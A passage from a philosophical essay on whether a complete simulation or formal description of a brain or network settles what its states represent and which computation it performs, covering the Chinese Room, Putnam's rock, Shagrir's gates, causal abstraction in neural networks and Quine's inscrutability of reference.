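Precision is a more practical worry. Quantities in the brain vary continuously, whereas a computer stores a limited number of digits. Turing noted that a small error in the size of an impulse reaching a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it. If errors double at every step and a simulation starts with an error of one part in a billion, after 30 steps the error has grown by a factor of 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, and the simulation no longer resembles the original. Ten more binary digits of precision would give about ten more steps. A computer with enough digits can therefore follow a chaotic process like this for any fixed length of time, but only if someone has measured the starting state just as precisely, which no one could do for a living brain.

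Turing had a better solution than adding digits, which he illustrated with the differential analyser, a machine that calculated with continuous quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict its exact answers, but it could give answers of the right sort. Asked for the value of π, it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Someone questioning both machines would find it very hard to tell them apart. Brains are noisy too, and a brain started twice from nearly the same state would probably not do exactly the same thing, so it is reasonable to ask only that a simulation produce the same kinds of outcome with nearly the same probabilities.

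How accurate a simulation must be depends on what we want it to preserve. The door device from earlier adds 1.386 to x for each "open" report, subtracts it for each "closed", and pushes if x ends above 0. If a simulation rounds 1.386 to 1.4, it still pushes in the same cases, because the sign of x depends only on which report was more frequent. But if x is a credence, the simulation is slightly wrong, since one "open" now gives a probability of 0.802 instead of 0.8. This is an error only if we have already interpreted x. So "any accuracy we need" in the second premise may already depend on a view about what the states represent.

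Dreyfus also doubted that simulating the brain's physics was feasible, citing H. J. Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. Bremermann's conclusion was about theorem proving and pattern recognition, where the number of possibilities grows exponentially. Whether his limit rules out simulating a brain depends on how much detail the simulation needs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes feasibility studies in which large clusters of processors ran simulations approaching the scale of the human brain, using simplified neurons. Simulating every molecule would be far harder, but the argument requires only that it be possible in principle.

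### How much to simulate

Zanichelli and colleagues use stricter terms, in which a simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an *emulation* also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly, but would most likely invent something if we asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The argument needs an emulation, because we want to formalise the processing.

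Nobody knows which details such a model has to include. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it might need glial cells (brain cells other than neurons), direct electrical connections between neurons, or the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. The data are also incomplete, because no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. A wiring diagram leaves much about each neuron's behaviour unspecified, and passive recordings often don't fill the gaps, so researchers also need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and see what changes.

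Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence that a model has these details right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected the wiring diagram of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fruit fly body. They then trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The combination walked very realistically, although no such animal exists and they call it biologically meaningless. The training had made up for the mismatch between the worm and the fly.

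This is a reason for caution about some widely publicised fly simulations. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had put a model of a whole fruit fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, in control of a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published the code for the brain model but not for its connection to the body. Later that year, the release of a new fly wiring diagram led to many online videos, including one of a virtual fly playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked for the code behind these demonstrations and found that most of them lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly made little use of what it saw and could play only the one piece of music it had trained on.

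Some people would object that simulating a brain alone is not enough. Dreyfus, in a later chapter of *What Computers Can't Do*, observes that if the body turns out to be indispensable for intelligent behaviour, we have to ask whether a computer can simulate the body as well. In principle it can, since bodies obey the same physics as brains. How much of the body and its surroundings a simulation must include depends on its purpose:

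- To state the rules by which the brain's states change, we need only the brain and a description of its possible inputs.
- To find out which states will actually occur, we also need the inputs themselves, either from recordings or from a simulated body in simulated surroundings.
- To find out what the states represent, we may need facts about the surroundings that make no difference to the inputs. The door device would go through the same states if its sensor were detecting a lamp.

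### What the program's symbols stand for

If all three premises are true, there is a program that reproduces the processing, and that program has an exact syntax and an exact semantics. The semantics is exact because the designers of a programming language define what each instruction does. For example, the instruction to add 1.386 to x means that the number in a certain register, a place where the computer stores a number, goes up by 1.386.

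The door device's whole program is three such instructions. We can use them to prove, for example, that x is 1.386 after two reports of "open" and one of "closed", and that the device then pushes. The proof includes no statement about a door. The words "open" and "closed" are just names for two signals on a wire, and the program would run the same way if we called them "signal 1" and "signal 2".

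We used three facts that aren't in the program to convert x into the probability that the door is open: each report is right 80% of the time, the reports are independent, and the odds were even at the start. Suppose the sensor wears out and is now right only 60% of the time. After two "open" reports, x is still 2.77, which would mean a probability of 0.94 on the old interpretation. But each report now multiplies the odds by only 1.5, so the odds are 2.25 to 1 and the true probability is 0.69. We might say that the device has become overconfident about the door, or that x was never a credence. The program is the same either way, so we can't determine which is right by examining it.

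We could add the door and the sensor to the simulation. One register would hold 1 if the door is open and 0 if it is closed, and others would hold the sensor's signals. After three signals, the sign of x matches the state of the door in 89.6% of runs and the majority of the signals in every run. If x represented whatever it matched most closely, it would represent the signals, but we would normally interpret it as representing the door. The larger simulation contains more of the relevant facts, but we still need a theory of how they bear on what x represents.

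The argument's conclusion is therefore true only in a limited sense. The simulation's code has a logical syntax, with reusable symbols and strict rules. But as Smolensky saw, those symbols stand for activities and connection strengths instead of concepts, so they do not give the simulated system a logical syntax. A program could use two exact instructions to simulate the sign flip that turned "Ann loves Bob" into "Bob loves Ann", and neither instruction would contain a symbol for Ann, Bob or love.

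Trained neural networks are the clearest test of the argument, because its premises are true of them without any idealisation. A network's design and connection strengths form a complete formal description of its processing, and anyone who copies them has a simulation with no error beyond rounding. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had all 68 connection strengths of their small network, but couldn't find the one belief about dogs and fur among them. Companies have published the billions of connection strengths in many large language models, yet researchers have to use other methods to find out what these models represent, and much of what they represent is still unknown. A complete formal description of a system is therefore not enough to tell us what it represents.

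### Creatures in the Game of Life

The same problem appears in a world with very simple physics. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, the world is a grid of square cells that are each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell becomes live if exactly three of its neighbours are live. These rules are the entire physics, so a computer can simulate the world perfectly.

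Some patterns in this world are easy to recognise. A glider, for example, is an arrangement of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. The rules cover only cells and their neighbours, and a complete record of the grid would list live and dead cells without identifying any gliders. But it is easy to define a glider in terms of cells and to write a program that finds them all.

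In an online discussion with Taylor, a reader asked her to imagine a Game of Life world in which intelligent creatures have evolved. They talk to each other, refer to things around them, make decisions and consider what would have happened if they had acted differently. The reader argued that someone watching from outside could understand all this mechanically. When a creature refers to something, that is just part of a process by which creatures model their surroundings and share information. Some of the creatures might conclude that reference must be a fundamental part of reality, and the observer would see that they were confused. The reader then asked why we should think our own case is different.

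Taylor replied that the observer starts with only the state of the grid at each step, not with creatures or references. Finding the creatures takes philosophical work, because concepts such as reference come from how we use them and aren't defined in terms of cells. We have to propose ways of connecting these concepts to the grid and judge how well each one fits.

Both of them could be right. The reader's point was that nothing has to be added to the grid for the creatures to refer to things. Taylor can accept this, because her point was that the grid doesn't come with an index of who is referring to what. The observer in the story seems to understand the creatures easily because the story describes them from the start as talking and deciding. Someone who received only the record of live and dead cells would have to discover that the creatures were doing these things. They could search the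 record for gliders using an exact definition, but we have no such definition for references.

### What a simulation does provide

Simulation can still help us understand a mind. With a good enough simulation of a brain, we could predict what the person will do. Turing's program on the Manchester computer was nearly impossible to predict from its outputs alone, but someone with a copy could get the next answer by running it. We could also change the state of one simulated neuron and run the simulation again, or restart it from an earlier moment and give the simulated person different news. Nobody could do this as precisely with a living person.

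There are already modest examples. In 2024, researchers including Philip Shiu published a computer model of the whole fruit fly brain. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes their report that activating the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons accurately predicted which other neurons respond to tastes and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. Findings like these help us interpret a state because they show its causes and effects. In the door device, we could set x to 1.386 by hand and observe that the device pushes even if no report has arrived. This would show that x controls the pushing, which is part of the case for interpreting x as a belief about the door.

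Searle argued that simulations don't explain what they simulate. A word processor simulates a typewriter very well, but typewriters don't work by running word processing software. This objection is fair against a model that matches only outputs, but weaker against one that reproduces the internal causes, since we can use such a model to find out which causes matter. A weather program doesn't cause hurricanes, but its equations describe how air and water move, which helps to explain hurricanes.

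A simulation of Karl, the man in Lewis's thought experiment, would provide many of the facts that Lewis started from, including what Karl would have done in other circumstances. If Lewis was right that the physical facts determine Karl's attitudes, and if the simulation covers everything relevant, then those attitudes are already fixed even though no one has worked them out. Facts *fix* a content if two systems can't share those facts but differ in that content. *Stating* the content means identifying it, for instance by saying that Karl believes the door is open.

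An answer can be fixed and still be very hard to state. The number 8,051 fixes its prime factors, since no other primes multiply to give it, but most people would need a while to find that they are 83 and 97. The prime factors of a thousand-digit number are just as fixed, but finding them could take longer than anyone could wait.

Taylor's essay describes a mind that might be like this, using *homomorphic encryption*, a way of running a program on scrambled data to get a scrambled answer that only someone with the right key can read. Suppose that a digital mind can have beliefs, and that someone runs one in encrypted form with the key beside the computer. Taylor argues that it still has beliefs, because the encryption only adds a layer between the program and the machine. Moving the key a centimetre away shouldn't change what the mind believes, so repeating the move until the key is a light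 year away shouldn't either, and nor should destroying the key there. The computer's physical state would then fix the mind's beliefs, but even someone who knew that state completely couldn't work them out in any practical amount of time.

This depends on assumptions a reader could reject. Some people deny that a digital computer could have beliefs at all, and nobody has proved that this kind of encryption is secure. J Bostock, a commenter on the essay, suggested that finding the right high-level description might be the hard part for any mind, and that encryption might not make it much harder. jessicata answered that if the encryption is secure, searching for the right description is also too hard. As far as we know, brains aren't encrypted, so their contents may be much easier to discover. But her example shows that a content isn't necessarily readable just because the physical facts determine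 it.

Whether the simulation itself has beliefs is a separate question. We could use a simulation of Karl to study what Karl believes even if the program has no beliefs, just as meteorologists can study a real storm with a simulation that produces no rain. Searle denied that running the right program could ever be enough for having beliefs.

### The Chinese Room and Rapaport's reply

In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines himself in a room with a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in stories and questions in Chinese, which he doesn't understand. By following the instructions, which identify Chinese symbols only by their shapes, he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same program would have nothing that he lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding,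 and therefore that syntax is not sufficient for semantics.

Searle also considered a program that simulates the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man turning valves in a huge system of water pipes, whose connections correspond to synapses, so that the right Chinese answers come out. Searle thought it clear that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and absurd to say that the two together do. He added that the man could in principle memorise the pipes and do all the firings in his imagination, so that he was the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. Searle argued that the pipes have the same formal structure as the brain but lack its causal power to produce understanding.

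Yee, in *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing*, objects that the room contains two computations. One is the man looking up instructions and carrying them out. He could do this with any instructions, which makes him what computer scientists call a universal machine. The other is the computation that the instructions describe, which turns Chinese questions into Chinese answers. Yee compares a calculator that can only add with a general-purpose computer running a program that describes the calculator. The computer itself only follows instructions, and the adding belongs to the computation that the program describes. So the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't rule out understanding in the computation that his instructions describe. Yee admits that this doesn't show that the computation does involve understanding. To conclude that, we would have to trust a test of conversation,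 or know that the computation does what the brains of Chinese speakers do.

In the water pipe example, we do know this, at least for the pattern of firing, so the disagreement is over whether having the same pattern is enough. People who don't find it absurd that the man and the pipes together could understand will want more than Searle's intuition, and his argument about the man's imagination is meant to provide it. Yee's objection applies to that argument too, since the man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the computation he carries out in his head involves no understanding. But the room does support the more modest conclusion that the man could memorise every instruction, and so have a complete formal description of the process, without learning that a certain symbol means "hamburger". With enough study he might work it out, as code breakers do, but he doesn't need to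 in order to follow the instructions.

William Rapaport answers Searle by treating symbols and their meanings as one system. In his article for the American Philosophical Association, he starts with a set S of symbols and a set T of the things they mean. Semantic relations link members of S to members of T, so if we combine the two sets into one set U, those relations hold within U. Rapaport defines syntax as the study of properties and relations within a single system, so the semantics of S is part of the syntax of U.

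Rapaport applies this to the brain. When a person sees a hamburger, some neurons fire, and when the person hears the word "hamburger", others do. Both patterns occur in the same brain, so the link between the word and the image is a relation within one system. A computer with a camera could have a similar link. He also argues that we usually understand one thing in terms of another we already understand, but that this can't go on forever. Eventually we must understand something just by getting used to it, which means learning how its parts relate to each other.

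If U includes the outside world, Rapaport's argument shows that semantics doesn't require anything mysterious, because whatever makes a symbol mean hamburger is a relation between things that exist anyway. But Searle was talking about the syntax of S, and Rapaport's conclusion is about the syntax of U, so they could both be right. Combining the sets also doesn't tell us which of the relations in U matters. For the door device, the syntax of U would include both that x usually matches the door and that x always matches the majority of the signals, and we would still have to decide whether x represents the door or the majority.

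In *Semiotic Systems*, Rapaport relies on the version of U that is entirely inside the head. He holds that thinkers have direct access only to internal representatives of things. When someone looks at a pink ice cube, its light makes some neurons fire, though nothing in the brain is pink or cubic. Other neurons fire when the person thinks "That's a pink ice cube", and the brain connects the two. Rapaport accepts that there is also a causal link to the real ice cube, but treats it as external. He says that an agent living in a virtual world inside its own program, and falsely believing that world to be real, would be in the same situation as us, because both the agent and we have to work with what is represented inside us.

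Moving the door device's wire from the door sensor to a lamp sensor leaves every internal relation unchanged. If content depended only on internal relations, x would have the same content in both cases, and that content couldn't be that the door is open. Rapaport could accept this and say that the content for the device itself never involved a real door. Simulating the device alone would then be enough to fix the content. Anyone who thinks x is about the door has to count the causal link as part of what gives x its content, so a simulation has to include the door and the sensor as well.

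## Why a mechanism does not settle which computation it performs

So far we have assumed that the door device adds and subtracts. But a real device of this kind would contain voltages, and treating a certain voltage as the number 1.386 is already an interpretation. Physics doesn't settle which computation a device performs, so we have to ask that as well as what its numbers are about. We can see this even in a single logic gate, a small circuit that combines signals.

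### One gate, two computations

Suppose a gate has two input wires and one output wire. Each wire carries either a high or a low voltage, and the output is high only if both inputs are high. To describe this as a computation on the digits 1 and 0, we have to decide which voltage represents 1.

| Inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
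| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

A gate that outputs high voltage when both inputs are high, and low voltage otherwise, computes AND if high voltage represents 1 and low voltage represents 0. If low voltage represents 1 and high voltage represents 0, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

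Two readings of a gate can also differ in how they group its voltages. We then can't say that there is only one computation with two sets of names, as we could when both readings used the same two groups. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, describes a gate that distinguishes three ranges of voltage: low (0–3 volts), middle (4–6) and high (7–10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. If only high counts as 1, the gate computes AND. If middle and high both count as 1, it computes OR. When both inputs are in the middle range, so is the output, and all three voltages count as 0 under the AND reading but as 1 under the OR reading.

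Larger circuits can be ambiguous in the same way. Shagrir pairs this gate with another, whose output is high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and otherwise middle. If only high counts as 1, the pair adds two binary digits. Given two high voltages, the gates produce high and middle, which represent 1 and 0, or 2 in binary. If middle also counts as 1, the same outputs represent 1 and 1, and the device is two OR gates.

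### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In 1988 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system (an object exposed to outside influences) realises every finite automaton that has no inputs. He assumed that physical fields vary continuously and that the object is never in exactly the same total state twice.

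Shagrir illustrates the proof with an automaton that alternates between two states, P and Q, and a rock that we watch from 12:00 to 12:06. The rock's complete physical state is p₀ at noon, p₁ a minute later, and so on up to p₆. These seven states are all different. We can define state *a* as being in p₀, p₂, p₄ or p₆, and state *b* as being in p₁, p₃ or p₅. The rock then goes through *a, b, a, b, a, b, a*. If *a* stands for P and *b* for Q, it has gone through the automaton's states in the right order.

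This works for any automaton because we choose the groups to fit it. For one that cycles through P, Q and R, we would put p₀, p₃ and p₆ in one group, p₁ and p₄ in another, and p₂ and p₅ in a third. With two labels and seven moments there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences, and the rock fits all of them equally well. The groups don't help us predict anything either. To find out whether the rock will be in *a* or *b* at 12:07, we have to work out what the automaton does next and then put the rock's new state in that group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the philosopher Jack Copeland objected to such mappings because people construct them after the fact.

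The conclusion is weaker for automata with inputs and outputs. If an automaton must respond to particular physical inputs with particular physical outputs, a rock does not realise it. But Putnam argued that any object with the right inputs and outputs realises every automaton that would produce them. He was arguing against the view, which he had once proposed, that having a mind consists in having the right computational organisation. If a rock has every such organisation, it has ours too. And if only inputs and outputs distinguish us from the rock, the theory is only about behaviour.

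Searle made a similar claim in less detail. He said that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in it has the same structure as the program. By his reasoning, a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. He concluded that computation exists only relative to an observer. He also thought a stricter definition of computation could rule out the claim about walls, and most of his critics have tried to provide one.

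### Requirements that exclude the rock

We could require the mapping to be right about what the object would have done, as well as what it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms up in the morning sun, passing through temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 count as 0 and the other two count as 1, the rock seems to flip a digit at every step. But in the evening a rock at temperature T might cool down instead, so this 0 doesn't always lead to a 1. We could also require each state to cause the next. This excludes the rock too, because the sun causes the changes.

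Both readings of the ordinary gate pass these tests. Any input voltages we apply cause the output that AND requires if high voltage is 1, and the output that OR requires if low voltage is 1. The readings of Shagrir's three-voltage gate pass for the same reason.

The tests also allow some mappings nearly as strange as Putnam's. Chalmers, who proposed such requirements in reply to Putnam, proved that even under them, any object containing a clock and a dial realises every finite automaton without inputs. The clock moves reliably from one state to the next whatever happens around it, and the dial can have a setting for each possible starting state of the automaton. We can assign an automaton state to every combination of setting and time, including combinations that never occur. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. The method extends to automata with inputs if the object also has a memory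 that records every input.

Chalmers therefore also required structure within each state. The states of Putnam's automata are simple labels such as P. A *combinatorial state automaton* has states with several parts, just as a computer's state consists of the contents of all its registers. To realise one, an object needs a separate physical component for each part, and the components must change in the right way from every possible combination of values. With 20 parts that can each be 0 or 1, there are just over a million combinations. Chalmers accepts that a rock might realise an automaton with a single state, but not that it would run a word processor such as WordStar.

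Shagrir's pair of gates still meets Chalmers's conditions both as an adder and as two OR gates, because every wire is a separate component and every combination of inputs leads to the right output. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith suggested that physical states should count as the same computational state only if they resemble each other. This excludes the scattered groups of rock states, but a range from 0 to 6 volts seems as natural as one from 4 to 10.

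Anderson and Piccinini's 2024 proposal may exclude more. They require a physical state to reveal exactly as much about the course of the computation as the computational state it stands for. The warming rock fails because its temperature shows whether a 0 is the first or the second, and the digit alone doesn't. If the requirement covers what a state reveals about earlier steps, Shagrir's gate seems to compute neither AND nor OR. A 0 from an AND gate leaves open whether one or both inputs were 0, but a low output from Shagrir's gate shows that both were low. A 1 from an OR gate leaves open whether one or both inputs were 1, but a high output from Shagrir's gate shows that both were high. The ordinary gate passes under both readings because each of its two voltages stands for exactly one digit.

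### Function and content

Piccinini's *mechanistic account* adds that a system computes only if it has the function of processing signals by a rule, and the rule depends on differences between the signals rather than on their physical medium. Rocks and walls have no such function, so on this account they don't compute. The account also makes sense of errors. A broken calculator that gives the wrong answer has failed to compute what it should, whereas on a purely causal account it has successfully computed something else.

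The ordinary gate's function is to produce a high voltage if and only if both inputs are high. This doesn't determine which voltage counts as 1, so a defender of the account could say that AND and OR are two descriptions of one computation. For the three-voltage gate, the defender could look at the rest of the machine. If the next component responds to low and middle voltages in the same way, the relevant grouping puts those two together, which makes the gate an AND gate.

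Shagrir thinks content determines which computation a device performs. He argues that a device can realise several automata at once, but that we may count only one of them when we classify the device by what it computes, and a different one if the device has a different job. Since the device's internal physical properties are the same in both jobs, they can't determine which automaton counts. He imagines moving a sensor from a visual system to another environment, where it does an auditory task. Suppose low and middle signals had the same content in the old environment, while middle and high signals have the same content in the new one. Shagrir says the sensor now performs a different computation, though nothing inside it has changed.

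Shagrir holds that the computation depends on which signals share a content, not on what that content is. If two signals that represented green and red came to represent apples and oranges, the computation would be the same. On his account, what the voltages represent therefore determines which computation the three-voltage gate performs. But if we swap the contents of high and low in the ordinary gate, the same signals still share a content, so the computation presumably stays the same, even though the gate now represents a different function of 1s and 0s. Piccinini and several others reject his argument.

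If Shagrir is right, we can't discover what a brain computes without already knowing something about what its states represent. Piccinini has objected that this would make computational theories of content circular, because they use what a brain computes to explain what its states represent. Shagrir replies that a theory can avoid the circle only if it also explains the relevant contents in non-mental terms. Content must also depend on more than how an observer chooses to interpret a state, since otherwise we could again interpret any wall as computing anything.

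### The same problem in neural networks

To show that a neural network uses a particular algorithm, researchers need a test that mappings like the rock's would fail. One widely used test is based on *causal abstraction*, a relation in which a simpler algorithm correctly describes a detailed mechanism both when researchers only observe the mechanism and when they intervene on it. This definition includes the counterfactual and causal requirements.

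For example, a network might take four objects as input and judge whether the first two stand in the same relation as the last two. The answer is yes for AABB, where both pairs match, and for ABCD, where neither does, but no for AABC. One algorithm checks the first pair, then the last pair, and then compares the results. Suppose we run this algorithm on AABB but replace its result for the first pair, "same", with its result for the first pair of ABCC, "different". The final answer then changes from yes to no. If the network uses this algorithm, copying some part of its state from a run on ABCC into a run on AABB should cause the same change. Such a replacement is an *interchange intervention*. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's answer after the corresponding replacement.

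The relevant part of the state need not be a single unit. An *alignment map* is a reversible function that converts the activities in a layer into an equal number of new variables. Researchers assign some of these variables to steps in the algorithm, replace their values, and convert everything back into activities. For "Ann loves Bob", the map was the simple calculation that turned the activities 5, −1, 6 and 4 into (2, 5), or Ann, for the lover and (3, 1), or Bob, for the loved. If we replace the lover with (3, 1) and convert back, the activities become 6, 0, 2 and 0, which is the pattern for "Bob loves Bob". All four activities change, even though we replaced only the lover. In trained networks, nobody knows the map in advance, so a program adjusts it until the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

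Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could put them in a numbered list, as we can with sentences.
- Different inputs produce different activities in every layer, so each layer keeps all the information about the input.
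- For every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activity that would produce it.
- The network has enough units and layers to fit the steps of the algorithm in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem covers interventions that, like the one above, insert values that other inputs would produce. Much like Putnam's argument, which requires the rock to be in a different state at every moment, it requires the network to be in a different state for every input. A complicated enough map can then label each state individually. It can label the state for AABB "same" and the state for ABCC "different" even if the network never compares the objects. After an intervention, the map can convert the resulting state into activity that produces whatever answer the algorithm predicts.

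Unlike the rock, the network passes a causal test. If we use the map to change one of the new variables, the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's and Searle's. Causal and counterfactual requirements don't prevent triviality if the map is unrestricted.

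Sutter and colleagues found such maps in experiments. They trained a small three-layer network on the four-object task, where it was right more than 99% of the time. With linear maps, the accuracy of the interventions fell substantially in the third layer, as if the results for the two pairs were easy to find only in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy even on untrained networks with random connection strengths, which the theorem doesn't cover because they can't do the task.

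The team also tested language models of various sizes on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm had one internal variable, for the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, including two sizes at which even trained models can't do the task.

Some attempts to learn a map failed. One algorithm for the four-object task stores a copy of the first object, and its accuracy stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were too small for it. In the language models, a map trained on sentences with one set of names did badly on sentences with other names. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

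### Why researchers restrict themselves to linear maps

Most researchers who use this test allow only linear maps, in which each new variable is a weighted sum of the activities. A linear map must use the same weights for every input, so it can't label each state individually. For example, a rotation of 16 activities has only 120 adjustable numbers, however many inputs there are. With this restriction, the theorem no longer applies, and the results look more sensible. In the largest language model, the accuracy of a complex non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout training, while that of a linear map rose roughly as the model learned the task.

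This restriction makes sense if networks represent the variables they use as directions in the space of activities, an assumption called the *linear representation hypothesis*. One reason to believe this is that the rest of a network can easily use information in this form. But small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols have learned clearly non-linear representations. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no large pretrained language model that uses a non-linearly represented variable, though this is weak evidence if most researchers look only for linear representations.

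We can't easily test the linear hypothesis with a method that already assumes it. If we give it up, we have to choose between simple maps that fit fairly well and complicated maps that fit perfectly, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because linear maps follow the language model's learning so closely, but admit that they can't justify this formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself did, which suggests that the map was performing part of the task.

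A linear map can pass the test for the wrong reason. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider the rule that a sentence about a man takes a singular verb and a sentence about a woman takes a plural one. English has no such rule, so a competent language model shouldn't use it. But suppose one number in the model is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and another, unrelated number makes the next verb singular if it is negative and plural if it is positive. For "the man", both numbers are −1. Suppose also that a linear map converts them into two new variables, the gender number and the verb number minus the gender number, which here are −1 and 0. Replacing the gender number with its value for a woman gives 1 and 0. Converting back gives 1 for gender and 1 for the verb, so the verb becomes plural, as the rule predicts. The verb changes only because the map made the verb number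 depend on the gender number, since the model itself never used gender to choose the verb.

They proved that a linear map like this exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations, under stricter conditions. In a real language model, they found a map that made the verb follow the subject's gender, and it was only slightly more flexible than a rotation.

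The same team found a more plausible example in arithmetic. Earlier researchers had proposed that language models might carry a one, as we do when we add 27 and 64 by the usual method. In Llama 3.1 8B, the team found a map that did well on interventions such as replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the lack of one in 18 + 11, which should change the answer from 91 to 81. But deleting the two dimensions that the map used only reduced the model's accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this doesn't prove that the model never uses those dimensions, but it doesn't depend on them to add.

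### Whether there is one right algorithm

Even very strict limits on how an algorithm's steps map onto a network can leave several algorithms that fit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this in several ways, such as checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A". The researchers looked for an algorithm's steps only in groups of whole units, without rotating the activations. Both algorithms they tested matched the network perfectly, each in several places. They also searched for smaller parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, and found many, each with several consistent interpretations.

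Geiger and colleagues accept that, if we allow any map, every algorithm for a task has an implementation in every suitable network. Someone with the right map could use the algorithm to control the network. But they deny that every implementation provides a good explanation, because we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't observed. Suppose a child does the four-object task using pairs of shapes and faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child does the task by checking each pair and comparing the results, they should also succeed with pairs of arrows. Failure would suggest that we had the wrong algorithm, or that it was less general than we thought. By this standard, a map that works for only one set of names explains little about a language model.

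This gives researchers a reason to restrict maps without assuming that all representations are linear. The best restriction might be different for brains and artificial networks. It also gives them a reason to say that a network has made a mistake. If a network does the task correctly except on one pair of objects, an algorithm with that exception built in describes the network perfectly, and under this description the network never makes a mistake. We can say that the network wrongly represents the two objects as the same only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, which fits slightly less well but may predict more.

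Testing predictions on new inputs won't always narrow the candidates to a single algorithm. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are no new ones on which the two algorithms' outputs could differ. But Geiger and colleagues also want explanations to predict how a system will behave after further training, and two algorithms that fit equally well now might lead to different predictions about that.

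## Why one computation allows several sets of beliefs and goals

Even if we set aside the worry that any object performs any computation, and agree on what a system computes, we can still disagree about its beliefs and goals. We might agree that the door device keeps a running total, x, and pushes if x ends above 0, but disagree about what x represents and what the device is trying to achieve. Some rival interpretations differ so subtly that nobody would ever need to choose between them, but others give the same system opposite goals.

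### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known example in 1960. A linguist is studying a language that no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". Further observation could rule out other meanings, such as "food" or "let's go hunting". "Undetached rabbit part", meaning a part such as an ear that is still attached to its rabbit, is harder to rule out. Whenever a rabbit is nearby, so are attached rabbit parts, so people would say "gavagai" on the same occasions with either meaning.

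The linguist could point to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai. If the speaker says yes, "gavagai" seems to mean the whole animal, because an ear and a foot are different parts. But the linguist has to ask in the local language, and can only guess which expression means "is the same as". If that expression really means "belongs to the same animal as", yes is also the right answer if "gavagai" means "rabbit part". The linguist can always keep "rabbit part" as the translation of "gavagai" by changing the translations of other words.

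Quine concluded that there is no fact about which of these things the word refers to, a thesis known as the inscrutability of reference. Calvo Garzon (1999) explains in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis* that Quine also held that translators could disagree about the meanings of whole sentences, but that the rabbit example supports only the thesis about words. Quine thought the thesis about words also applied to speakers of our own language. When a neighbour says "rabbit", we assume she is talking about whole animals, but everything she says also fits the alternative.

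### Exchanging the doors

Hilary Putnam showed how to construct such alternatives for any language. In the ordinary interpretation of our small formal language, a names the front door, b names the back door and G means "is open". In a new interpretation, a names the back door, b names the front door, and G applies to a door if the *other* door is open. Ga then means that the door other than the back door is open.

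| Front door | Back door | G applies to (ordinary) | G applies to (new) | Ga on both | Gb on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | both doors | both doors | true | true |
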